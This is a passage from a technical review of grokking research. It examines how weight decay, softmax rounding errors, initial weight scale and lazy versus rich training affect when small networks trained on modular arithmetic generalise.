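All five of Manir and Rupa's networks of width 512 generalised at a weight size between 0.016 and 0.025, and they conclude from this that networks of a given width generalise at a characteristic weight size. This is weak support for a fixed threshold, because the same transformer design produced both ends of the range, 0.0254 with λ = 1 and 0.0160 with λ = 5, and each setting was run only once.

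*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) provides stronger evidence against it. Across 70 runs on three tasks, Lin and Wang saved the complete training state at thousands of points after the network had fitted its data but before it generalised. From each point they restarted training several times, briefly raised or lowered λ, restored it, and recorded when the network generalised. This produced 239,260 continuations.

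In a typical run on the main task, deciding whether two numbers are both odd or both even, the network fitted the training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy around epoch 9,600. Before about epoch 5,000, briefly increasing weight decay sometimes sped up generalisation and sometimes slowed it down. After about epoch 5,500, although test accuracy was still at chance, the effect became consistent. Larger increases in decay made the network generalise sooner, and larger cuts delayed generalisation more.

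Throughout this plateau, decay controlled how fast training progressed, yet the weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value when the network fit the training data. This is possible if the learning step builds up useful weights about as fast as decay removes the others, but then the norm is a poor measure of how far along training is.

### How decay can drive learning after the fit

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) explains why weight decay should determine the speed of grokking even if the weight norm does not. The theory covers networks trained with squared error, where the target output is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all the others. A network can rank the right answer first on every training pair while its outputs still differ from these targets. Weight decay stops the outputs from reaching the targets, and the remaining error continues to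 change the features.

The theory splits the target into separate components, which for modular addition are waves. For each component, let S be the strength with which small changes in the weights can move the output in that direction. (Researchers read S off the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how the outputs respond to small weight changes.) Early in training the features hardly change, so S is roughly constant. In a two-layer network, the share of the component that remains as error is then

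2λ / (S + 2λ)

where λ is scaled relative to the error term in the loss. With λ = 0.01, a component with S = 1 has 2% of its target left over, and one with S = 0.01 has 67%. The largest relative errors are in the components that the current features represent worst.

That error feeds back into the features. Pracher and colleagues derive an approximate equation for the later, slower stage:

dS/dt = 2λ · ( q / (S + 2λ) − S )

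Here q combines the size of the target component with how strongly an error in it makes S grow. The first term is growth driven by the leftover error, and the second is shrinkage from weight decay. Because λ multiplies the whole right-hand side, a smaller λ slows both, and the natural unit of time is again 1/(ηλ) updates. With λ = 0 there is no leftover error, and in this approximation S stops changing.

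The equation also yields an upper limit on λ. S stops growing at

S* = −λ + √(λ² + q)

which gets smaller as λ increases. Take q = 1 and suppose the network generalises only once S reaches 0.5. With λ = 0.1, S can grow to 0.90, which is enough. With λ = 0.75, it approaches 0.5 but never gets there, and for larger λ no amount of training will help. Just below the limit the wait becomes very long, because growth slows almost to a standstill.

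Accuracy can jump even though S grows smoothly. A test answer becomes correct only when the correct logit exceeds all the others. If this happens at a similar value of S for many test pairs, their answers become correct at about the same time.

The derivation needs some strong assumptions. It treats each wave separately, without interactions between them. It also assumes that correcting an error strengthens the features behind it (a positive q), which the researchers observe but do not prove. It describes plain gradient descent on squared error, whereas the standard recipe uses AdamW and cross-entropy.

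### The grid of 7,560 networks

To test the theory, Pracher and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 256 neurons on 368 of the 529 pairs for addition modulo 23. They combined 84 learning rates with 90 values of λ and gave every network 24,000 updates. They then sorted the results into four outcomes, with a threshold of 90% accuracy. These are their example runs, with the length of training converted into decay times:

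| Outcome | Definition | η | λ | Length of run in decay times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting | training accuracy never passes the threshold | 28.7 | 0.00019 | 131 |
| Memorisation | only training accuracy ends above it | 0.87 | 0.000033 | 0.7 |
| Grokking | training and test accuracy both end above it | 2.36 | 0.00012 | 6.7 |
| Forgetting | training accuracy passes it, then ends below | 1.43 | 0.00125 | 43 |

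The learning rates look very large because the loss averages over 8,464 output values, which makes the gradients tiny. The term "grokking" is used loosely here, since it doesn't require a delay between fitting and generalising. The example run did show a delay, passing 90% test accuracy at update 8,300, or 2.3 decay times.

At low λ, the border between memorisation and grokking lies near 2.6 decay times. Its position depends on η and λ mostly through their product, as the theory predicts, but its slope on logarithmic axes is −1.17 instead of −1. At higher λ, networks stop generalising near λ = 0.0007 and stop fitting the training data near λ = 0.0008. Learning rates above about 19 make training unstable. The researchers located these limits by fitting their formulas to the grid, so the experiment supports the predicted shapes of the borders but provides little evidence on whether the theory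 could have predicted their positions.

A second grid of 1,890 small transformers, each trained for 60,000 updates, had the same overall layout. Among the networks that generalised, the median time to 80% test accuracy was 0.92 decay times. These transformers contain LayerNorm and attention, which violate an assumption of the theory, so the pattern also holds in some networks that the theory's derivation does not cover.

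Every network in each grid had the same random seed and the same training pairs, so individual points near a border are unreliable, as Ootani (2026) shows in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*. Ootani trained a tiny transformer 300 times on one processor thread and 300 times on four, with the same seeds. The two sets differed only in the order in which the computer added numbers, and therefore in how it rounded them. In 49 of the 300 pairs of runs, one network generalised and the other did not. However, the total number that generalised was nearly the same in both sets, at 74 and 81, so borders drawn through thousands of runs are much more reliable than any single run.

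The wait before generalisation also differs widely between experiments: about one decay time in Pracher's transformers, seven in Manir and Rupa's MLPs, ten in the standard recipe, and twenty or more in Manir and Rupa's transformers. These experiments also differ in architecture, optimiser, loss and data fraction. Converting to decay times makes runs with different λ comparable within one set-up, but no single number of decay times predicts when a network will generalise across set-ups.

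### Why the timing does not prove that features are changing

Pracher and colleagues warn that a wait proportional to 1/(ηλ) is not a sign of a circuit slowly forming, because models that learn no features show the same timing.

Ridge regression is the simplest example. It assigns a weight to each of a fixed set of features and penalises the squared weights. If there are more features than training examples, some combinations of weights have no effect on the training predictions. These combinations start at random values, which worsen predictions on unseen inputs until weight decay shrinks them. The shrinkage factor is exactly exp(−ηλs). Test error therefore falls long after training error, with a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), even though the features do not change.

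Pracher and colleagues measured how one network's features changed as it trained on addition modulo 97. Periodic structure in its kernel kept getting stronger between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had levelled off for much of that time. They also trained 40 pairs of networks with identical starting weights and data. For the first 3,000 updates, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel towards that of an already trained network. After that, both trained in the same way. The networks given the penalty reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 updates on average, and the others after 20,200. The penalty may have changed other things too, but this experiment is much better evidence than timing alone that the state of the features affects how long a network takes to generalise.

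Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measured the features in 20 networks trained on addition modulo 31 with a different optimiser, whose steps have a fixed length. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, every network kept perfect training accuracy and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. Over the same period, the share of the neurons' activity that depends only on the sum a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. The researchers also fitted new output weights to the neurons at each point, using only the training pairs. The new weights reached 90% test accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output weights did, so the features were good enough well before the network's output weights made full use of them.

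An idealised network in which every neuron has a single frequency would score 0.40 on the same measure of activity. The comparison is loose because the idealised network has a different activation function. But it suggests that training reaches 90% accuracy while the features are still far from clean, and that someone who stops then may not find a clean circuit.

### How strong may weight decay be?

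More training can often make up for too little weight decay, but not for too much, because the network then never fits the data or does not keep what it has learned. Several sweeps from 2026 show an upper limit on decay, but at very different values of λ.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on weight decay specifically for Fourier structure. The network has separate input weights for each of the two numbers, plus output weights. Early in training, each frequency in a neuron evolves independently. It has one part in each of these three sets of weights, and each part grows in proportion to the product of the other two. As with the three-layer path in the previous section, a frequency that starts out too small for the given λ dies out. As λ increases, fewer frequencies survive, and beyond some point none do.

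In the experiment, Wang and colleagues trained networks with 2,000 neurons on 80% of the table modulo 113 after replacing a tenth of the training labels with random ones:

| λ | Correct training labels | Random training labels | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | memorised | fails |
| 0.0001 | learned | memorised | almost 100% |
| 0.0005 | learned | ignored | generalises well |
| 0.001 | not learned | not learned | fails |

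The two middle rows have similar test accuracy but different mechanisms. The memorising circuit was still there at λ = 0.0001 but gone at 0.0005, where most neurons had shrunk to almost nothing and the few that had grown were strongly dominated by one frequency. The cleanest network came from the strongest decay that still allowed training, and doubling λ from there destroyed it. Manir and Rupa's MLP had a similarly sharp limit, with the fastest generalisation at λ = 0.001 and a failure to fit even the training pairs at λ = 0.002.

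Yet Manir and Rupa's transformer generalised in every run from λ = 0.1 to λ = 5, the highest value they tried. They describe the useful range of λ as narrow, which is true of their MLP but not of this transformer. The optimiser explains much of the difference. With plain gradient descent, a weight θ can only keep its size if the gradient of the loss is as large as λθ, and that gradient becomes small once the network fits its data. AdamW divides the gradient by its own recent size, so the learning step can stay close to the learning rate η even when the gradient is tiny. Decay removes ηλθ per update, so a weight can in principle grow to about 1/λ, which is 0.2 for λ = 5. Typical weights in the transformer were about a tenth of this.

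The older Adam, which includes the penalty in the loss, behaves like gradient descent in this respect because it divides the penalty's gradient in the same way as the rest of the gradient. Wang and colleagues used it for their main runs and found that AdamW needed about 1,000 times more weight decay for a similar effect, so a value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the optimiser.

AdamW doesn't make strong decay safe, though. Ootani trained the tiny transformer, which has 11,856 weights, on 80 of the 100 pairs for addition modulo 10 and counted a run as successful if it reached 70% test accuracy. The success rate was 20% at λ = 0, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1. Ootani reports ten runs per value, which cannot produce a rate of 27%, but the difference between the first two rates could easily be due to chance. The runs lasted at most 7,500 updates, about a fifth of a decay time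 at λ = 0.01, so a result similar to that at λ = 0 would be expected.

It is not settled why λ = 1 ruined Ootani's network while λ = 5 did not harm Manir and Rupa's. Width is one plausible reason. Ootani's network passes 16 numbers between its layers and Manir and Rupa's passes 512, and a network that adds up fewer terms needs larger weights to produce the same logits.

The size of the task also matters. Nanda and colleagues found that with modulus 53, networks never generalised at λ = 1 but did at λ = 5. They suggest that such a small table is easy to memorise, so only strong decay favours the generalising circuit. With modulus 401, networks generalised immediately at all six values of λ they tried, from 0.3 to 8.

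*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) gives the most precise estimate of a lower limit. In 210 runs on modular arithmetic, the border between memorising and generalising was at λ = 0.0158 (95% confidence interval 0.0109 to 0.0200). Very strong decay again led to collapse. An MLP and two kinds of recurrent network had different borders. If the wait before generalising is proportional to 1/(ηλ), the border should also move when the learning rate or the length of training changes, so 0.0158 applies only to this set-up.

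Nearly all of these sweeps measure only accuracy, so they don't show how clean the circuits are across the useful range of λ. In separate runs, Ootani examined the embeddings of networks that generalised and found that they did not arrange the digits on a clean Fourier circle, so a λ that reliably produces generalisation does not necessarily produce the textbook circuit.

### Is longer always cleaner?

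In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, the circuit became cleaner over the thousands of epochs after the network first fitted its data, until cleanup ended at epoch 14,000. But a longer delay before generalisation does not in itself produce a cleaner result. Manir and Rupa compared two MLPs with different activation functions. One generalised after a delay of 26,000 updates and the other after 80,000, yet the five strongest frequencies held about 75% of the embedding's Fourier energy in both. In their transformer, which generalised after a delay of only 12,000 updates, the figure was 98.5%. The transformer had gone through about 60 decay times, against 8 for the faster MLP, but it also had a different architecture and optimiser, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of decay. Each figure comes from a single run.

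Further training can also undo what a network has learned. In Pracher's example of forgetting, the network reached 94.8% training accuracy but ended at 20.4%, because weight decay (λ) was too strong for it to keep the weights it needed.

A more surprising reversal occurs in transformers that can solve a task in two ways. They can use in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from examples in the input and applying it without any change to the weights, or in-weights learning, which means storing the answers in the weights during training. Singh, Chan and Moskovitz (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on synthetic data for which either method gives correct predictions. In-context learning appeared first, but with more training it disappeared and in-weights learning took over, while the training loss kept falling.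 The same thing happened across a range of model sizes and datasets.

This is almost the reverse of grokking, because stored answers replace a method that works on new material. Someone who looked for the in-context circuit only at the end of training would conclude that it had never formed. Singh and colleagues found that a penalty on the squared weights may help in-context learning persist, which fits the idea that such a penalty discourages memorising.

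*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) later found the opposite in a simpler model. Without a penalty, the attention weight behind in-context learning keeps growing, ever more slowly, so the ability never fades. A squared penalty on the attention head can make the ability fade. As the network memorises the dataset, in-context learning has less left to contribute, and the gradient that maintains the attention weight shrinks. Once that gradient is about as weak as the penalty, the attention weight declines. In the paper's simulations the relevant quantity fell below 0.00001, so even a very weak penalty could be enough.

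The two findings are compatible if the effect of weight decay depends on which weights it penalises. In the simple model, it penalises only the attention head, so it removes in-context learning but does not penalise memorisation. In the transformers of Singh and colleagues, memorisation may have incurred a larger penalty than in-context learning.

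## Can a clean circuit form without weight decay?

When Nanda and colleagues set weight decay to 0 in their standard recipe, the network fitted its training pairs but never generalised. Since its excluded loss never rose, it probably never began to build the Fourier circuit. They present this as a typical run.

Their runs with dropout instead of weight decay used three random starts for each of three dropout rates. All six networks with 20% or 50% of their neurons switched off at each update generalised, while the three with 80% switched off did not. The table compares the six that generalised to one-layer networks trained with weight decay on 40 to 90% of the pairs.

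| Networks | Test loss | Gini, embedding | Gini, output weights | Key frequencies | Logit variance explained by the cosine formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, λ = 1 (six runs) | 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.62 to 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.91 | 2 to 5 | 64 to 99% |
| Dropout 20% (three runs) | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.19 to 0.20 | 0.45 to 0.46 | 8 to 9 | 71 to 74% |
| Dropout 50% (three runs) | below 10⁻⁸ twice, 0.02 once | 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.49 to 0.56 | 5 to 7 | 86 to 89% |

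Two of the networks with 50% dropout had a lower test loss than any of the networks with weight decay, but their embeddings were far less sparse. Even an extremely low test loss therefore doesn't show that a network has learned a clean circuit. The cosine formula still explains most of the two networks' logits, so dropout seems to produce a Fourier circuit with more frequencies and a larger unexplained remainder, rather than a completely different method.

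### How rounding can stop training

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, argue that networks without weight decay often fail to generalise because of rounding errors. The errors arise in the softmax, the function that turns logits z into probabilities:

p(correct) = e^z(correct) / Σ e^z(k)

The sum runs over all possible answers k, and the loss is −log p(correct). After fitting its training data, a network can still lower this loss by scaling up all its logits, and Prieto and colleagues found that the updates soon mainly have this effect. In the output layer, the cosine similarity between the update and the weights reached 0.9, where 1 would mean that the update only makes the weights larger. When λ = 0, there is no weight decay to counteract this growth.

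The logits then grow too large for the computer's arithmetic to handle accurately. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits, and the next one above 1 is roughly 1.00000012. When the computer adds anything smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1, the result rounds back to 1.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers, the first of which is correct. Their logits are 9, −9 and −9. Standard software subtracts the largest logit from all three, leaving 0, −18 and −18. Taking exponentials then gives 1 and two values of about 1.52 × 10⁻⁸.

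| | Exact | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the exponentials | 1.0000000305 | 1 |
| Loss | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient for the correct logit | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient for each wrong logit | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |

Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The example's gradient for its correct logit becomes zero, but its gradients for the wrong logits remain because the computer never adds them to 1. Collapse begins when the correct logit exceeds the log-sum-exp of the wrong logits by about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, or 36.7 in 64-bit.

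To test whether collapse stops learning, Prieto and colleagues trained unregularised MLPs on different shares of the table for addition modulo 113. With enough data, test accuracy rose until collapse set in, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit. With 40% of the table, test accuracy never rose at either precision. In another experiment, they switched off the gradients for the correct answers at epoch 6,000 in a network that was on its way to generalising, and the network stopped improving.

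This may not fully explain Nanda and colleagues' failed run. According to Barron and colleagues, Nanda's team computed the loss in 64-bit arithmetic, so collapse would have come much later.

### Generalising at λ = 0

If collapse is the obstacle, removing it should let networks generalise without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues did this in two ways. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

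s(z) = z + 1 if z ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − z) if z < 0

For the logits 9, −9 and −9 this gives 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The correct answer gets a probability of 98% and the loss is 0.02, far too large to disappear in rounding. With this change and λ = 0, MLPs trained on 40% of the table generalised, whereas with the ordinary softmax they had stayed at chance. Their weight norm rose substantially as they generalised, so generalisation requires neither weight decay nor shrinking weights.

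The second method, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that only rescales the weights θ:

g⊥ = g − ((θ · g) / (θ · θ)) θ

⊥Grad keeps only the part of the gradient at right angles to the weights. A transformer trained with it on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 updates, without first memorising. On modular addition, an MLP generalised sooner with ⊥Grad than with the best weight decay strength (λ) in a sweep. Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay helps mainly by counteracting the weight growth that ⊥Grad removes.

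That is a claim about generalisation, and they have much less evidence about the circuits. They plotted the Fourier components of the output weights of one MLP trained with StableMax and found sparsity similar to that in Nanda's networks. They call these "very superficial results", and they did not delete any frequencies to test whether the network relied on them. For ⊥Grad, they report accuracy and loss but no Fourier plot.

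The networks that Doshi and colleagues trained on partly random labels are better evidence, because the deletion tests showed that a circuit of clean waves had formed alongside the memorising one without weight decay (λ = 0). This suggests that the weight-decay threshold Wang and colleagues describe for Fourier structure doesn't apply to every set-up.

Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, penalised the size of the hidden layers' outputs instead of the weights. For a layer with d outputs, collected in a list h, the penalty is proportional to

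(‖h‖ − √d)² / d

so outputs that are too small cost something too. They trained MLPs on half the table modulo 97. With the penalty, networks generalised after about 2,460 epochs, compared with 15,540 for weight decay of 0.1 and 22,000 for dropout. The comparison run without the penalty kept a weight decay of 0.001, so this is not quite a test of λ = 0.

Tiwari and colleagues measured structure, but their results are hard to interpret. A fit with Fourier waves passed their threshold (R² above 0.9) at epoch 2,460 with the penalty and at epoch 34,200 without it. Yet they list the final test accuracy of the network without the penalty as 1.7%, so either its waves did not make it generalise or the two figures come from runs of different lengths. The penalised network also had an effective rank of 443 out of 512, so it spread its computation over most of the available directions, whereas a circuit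 with five frequencies needs about ten. The penalty may therefore have produced clear waves but not a circuit as sparse as Nanda's.

### The preference for large margins

Even without any penalty, gradient descent favours some solutions over others. The margin of an example is the correct logit minus the highest wrong one. When margins are large, an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−margin), so an example with a margin of 10 contributes about 7 times as much as one with a margin of 12. If the weights of a linear model double, these margins become 20 and 24, and the ratio rises to about 55. As the weights grow, training therefore concentrates increasingly on the examples with the smallest margins and turns the weights towards the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible.

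*The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) reports that Soudry and colleagues proved this for linear models, and that Lyu and Li extended the result to a class of neural networks. The process is extremely slow. In the linear case, the weight norm grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it is only about twice as large after a million steps as after a thousand. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that gradient descent with cross-entropy and no weight decay would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok. In practice, softmax collapse would end the process long before that.

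In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied modular addition in networks with one hidden layer and a squared activation function, trained on the complete table modulo p. They proved that if such a network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the largest possible margin for the total size of its weights, every neuron has a single frequency. The size of the weights is measured in a norm suited to this architecture.

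Each neuron has three lists of weights, one for each of its two inputs and one for its output. A frequency's contribution to the average margin is proportional to the product of its strengths in the three lists. If a neuron uses only one frequency, with a strength of 1 in each list, the product is 1. If it divides the same sum of squares equally between two frequencies, each strength is 0.71, each product is 0.35, and the total is 0.71. Concentration has the same advantage here as it does for paths through three layers under weight decay.

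The theorem also shows that every frequency appears in at least one neuron. For modulus 113 that would be all 56 frequencies, so although each neuron in the large-margin solution is clean, the network as a whole does not rely on a few key frequencies. Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network that solves the whole table without any Fourier sparsity, but it has a smaller margin.

They checked their trained networks for this structure. With the squared activation, nearly all the strength of a neuron's input weights was at one frequency. In a more ordinary network modulo 71, the share was about 90%. But these networks were trained with a small penalty on their weights. The theory describes the best solution as the penalty approaches zero. Training with a penalty of exactly zero may not find that solution in a reasonable time.

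The equations in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* suggest that the gradient alone can select one frequency per neuron when starting weights are very small. But Memana (2026) shows in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a one-neuron network trained on the full table without weight decay need not settle on a single frequency. This does not conflict with the margin theorem, which requires a much wider network.

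### Slingshots

Transformers trained without weight decay sometimes grok on a practical timescale. Thilak and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on modular division, using Adam with λ = 0. It fitted the training data by about step 300 and began to generalise after 100,000 steps. In between, the norm of its output weights repeatedly grew fast and then levelled off, and the training loss spiked each time. Thilak and colleagues call this cycle a slingshot. Test accuracy tended to jump at these spikes. When they raised ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator, to 10⁻⁵, both the spikes and the generalisation disappeared, even in runs of 500,000 updates. They saw no slingshots with plain gradient descent.

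Thilak and colleagues suspected that the weights were entering a region where the loss curves sharply. Liu and colleagues traced the spikes to softmax collapse instead:

1. Rounding removes the gradient for the correct logits but not for the wrong ones. The gradients no longer add up to zero, so the output weights for all answers drift in the same direction.
2. This drift and the average activation of the last hidden layer reinforce each other, and both grow exponentially. Meanwhile the gradients are tiny, so Adam's running average of their squares shrinks.
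3. The lead of some examples falls back below the rounding limit, and their gradients suddenly return. Adam divides them by an average that is still tiny, which produces a huge step. In the experiments, a typical weight moved by about 4 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1 × 10⁻⁵ before the spike, and the loss jumped to the level of random guessing.
4. The network fits the data again and the cycle restarts.

In 32-bit training on modular division, test accuracy jumped with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes. The first reported cases of grokking without weight decay used almost the same set-up, so they probably depended on a rounding error.

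The reason the spikes help is less clear. Liu and colleagues suggest that they push the network out of a poor solution. Barron and colleagues point out that in networks with LayerNorm, larger weights make each update relatively smaller, so the spikes act like an accidental reduction of the learning rate. Neither explanation covers sparsity. Thilak and colleagues found that the features barely changed while the norm was growing and changed quickly at the spikes, but nobody in this line of work checked whether the new features were clean waves. With weight decay, many of Nanda's one-layer networks grokked without slingshots.

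The fix that Barron and colleagues published in October 2026 removes the rounding error without changing the loss function. If m is the lead of the correct logit, standard software computes its gradient as 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1, which rounds to zero. They compute the mathematically equal expression

−e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m))

in which the small number survives in the numerator. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, this gives the right answer, −3.05 × 10⁻⁸.

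Barron and colleagues compared the standard and corrected losses at λ = 0, training a two-layer MLP on a² + b² modulo 97. With the standard loss, test accuracy reached 61%, then fell to 23% after a spike at around step 1,250. With the corrected loss, it continued to 85%. The same kind of network reached 100% on this task with λ = 0.2 and a different ε, so weight decay may still help after the rounding error is gone. Weight decay also limits the logits. On addition modulo 31, the logit lead levelled off near 18 with λ = 1 and Adam's usual ε, but kept rising at λ = 0. The experiments measured accuracy and logit leads, not Fourier structure, so we don't know whether the network that reached 85% had a clean circuit.

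## Why does the scale of the initial weights matter?

Multiplying all of a network's starting weights by the same number, α, can decide whether it generalises at once, after a long delay or never. Liu and colleagues showed this in *Omnigrok* and explained it by plotting training and test loss against weight norm. They trained networks at many weight norms, rescaling the weights to the chosen norm after every update. The training curve was L-shaped and the test curve U-shaped, because networks below a critical norm could not fit the training data, while above it only test loss rose.

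A network whose weights start far above the critical norm quickly finds a nearby solution that fits its training data. Only weight decay, or some weaker side effect of training, can then shrink the weights to the norm where test loss is low. A network with small starting weights has to grow them to fit the data, and it reaches the region of low test loss on the way.

The cleanest test used a "teacher" network with random weights and a "student" network of the same design. Liu and colleagues trained the student on 100 inputs paired with the teacher's outputs and tested it on 100 others. They counted a prediction as correct if its error was below 0.01.

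| Student's initial scale | λ = 0 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | generalises fast | generalises fast | generalises fast |
| α = 2 | never generalises | generalises after a long delay | generalises sooner |

In a finer sweep at α = 2, λ had no effect on how long the student took to fit the training data, but the time to generalise was inversely proportional to λ, as the waiting-time formula predicts.

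### Grokking on ordinary data

The same method produces grokking on tasks where it does not normally occur. Liu and colleagues trained a network on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images of handwritten digits in MNIST and enlarged its starting weights. The network soon fitted the training images, but its test accuracy improved much later. In the runs that timed this delay, the starting weights were enlarged ninefold.

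On IMDb film reviews, a recurrent network with α = 6, λ = 1 and 1,000 reviews fitted its training data within 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000. Generalisation came less suddenly than on arithmetic. On QM9, a database of small molecules, a network with α = 3 learned to predict how easily an electric field distorts a molecule. Its test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000 even though weight decay was zero, so something else in training must have moved the weights. Neither task showed a delay with the default scale.

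Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, also scaled up the initial weights of a one-layer transformer, by α = 10, and trained it on IMDb with weight decay λ = 0.01. Test accuracy stayed near chance (50%) for about 350,000 steps and then jumped to 87%.

Modular addition is unusual because networks grok it at the default scale. Liu and colleagues suggest that the right scale depends on how the network represents the numbers. With random embeddings, the later layers have to store the answer to each pair separately, which takes large weights. Once the embeddings are well organised, much smaller weights are enough, so the default scale is too large.

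Starting the transformer at α = 0.8 and holding its weight norm constant nearly removed the delay on the standard task, addition modulo 113. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together. Because the experiment changed both the initial scale and how the norm evolved during training, it doesn't show how much the smaller initial weights contributed.

### Lazy and rich training

The weight norm can't be the whole explanation. In many simple networks, doubling every weight multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a network can therefore give the same answers at any norm. Large starting weights don't rule out the right solution, so they must affect which solution training finds.

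A model with two weights, u and v, shows how. For an input x, its output is

f(x) = (u² − v²) x

Both weights, u and v, start at α, so the output starts at 0 for any α. Suppose the correct output for x = 1 is 1. Gradient descent with very small steps raises u and lowers v while keeping their product at α². It stops where u² − v² = 1.

| α | Final u | Final v | Change in u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.025 | 9.975 | 0.25% |
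| 1 | 1.272 | 0.786 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.010 | tenfold |

The larger the weights, the more a small change in them alters the output, so a model that starts with large weights needs to change them very little. The slopes of the output with respect to the two weights, 2ux and −2vx, act as the model's features. At α = 10 these features stay almost constant, so the model behaves like a linear model with fixed features, which is called lazy training. At α = 0.1 the features change a great deal, which is called rich training.

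The difference matters when several solutions fit the data. This happens, for example, if the model has a second input with its own pair of weights and is trained on a single example with inputs 1 and 0.5 and target 1. At α = 10, the values of u² − v² for the two inputs end at 0.80 and 0.40. At α = 0.1 they end at 0.95 and 0.10, and at α = 0.01 at 0.995 and 0.01. The lazy model uses both inputs. In the rich model, the input whose value grows faster early on extends its lead, as in the competition between frequencies inside a neuron, and ends up providing almost all of the output. Small initial weights can therefore produce a sparse solution even without weight decay.

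*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network groks when it first fits the data lazily, using its initial features, and later learns better ones. The researchers tested this by making training lazy in a second way, multiplying the network's output by a large constant. As with large initial weights, small changes to the weights then have large effects on the output. In a two-layer network, doubling the initial weights had about the same effect as multiplying the output by four.

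This let them separate the effect of laziness from the effect of the norm. When they lowered the output multiplier on the teacher-student task with doubled starting weights, the delay disappeared, even though the starting norm was unchanged. Lowering the multiplier also removed the delay on MNIST with enlarged weights. In the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, a multiplier of 0.15 made the delay almost invisible.

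Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on 90% of the table modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Its weight norm rose as it grokked, as in the StableMax runs, and a late change in the features can explain the delay. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation as unclear.

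A lazy start doesn't always delay generalisation. When Kumar and colleagues chose training labels that the initial features could represent well, test loss fell at once. With labels that matched the features less well, the network grokked, and with very badly matched labels it never generalised from the data it had. This fits what *Omnigrok* reports for the full MNIST dataset, where raw pixels are already a good enough representation and the default scale produces no grokking. In modular addition, the network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so its initial features help little with unseen pairs.

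### When does lazy training end?

In the two-weight model, weight decay shrinks u and v at the same rate. By the waiting-time formula, their product therefore falls from α² to about 1 after ln α decay times. By then, the weights no longer amplify small changes enough for lazy training to work.

Lyu and colleagues proved that a broad class of networks switches from lazy to rich training at about this time, which they write as (1/λ) log α because their unit of time includes the learning rate. Until shortly before the switch, the network makes the same predictions as a linear model with the initial features. The norm has already fallen a long way by then, but all the weights have shrunk by nearly the same factor. Soon after the switch, the weights satisfy conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for the largest possible margin, so the network may have found only a local optimum. The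 proof assumes infinitely small steps, an initial output of zero, a very large α and a very small λ. The two phases in the proof by Boursier and colleagues likewise lead first to the lazy solution and then to the rich one.

Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the addition table and plain gradient descent. At the default scale, the network fitted the training pairs within a million updates and generalised after roughly ten million, or about two decay times. Raising α from 1 to 100 delayed generalisation further. They set the output weights to zero at the start of these runs, because a large α would otherwise have produced huge random outputs and unstable training.

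Their simpler experiments show that the rich solution isn't always better. They trained the many-input version of the u² − v² model on 256 examples with 100,000 inputs each, of which only three determined the label. The model fitted the examples quickly but reached 100% test accuracy much later, after it switched to a sparser solution. They then used a task in which the label depended on a random mixture of all the inputs. The lazy solution had 100% test accuracy on this task. Continued training again made the solution sparser, but because the label depended on all the inputs, test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the level of guessing. Lyu and colleagues call this misgrokking.

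### Composing or memorising

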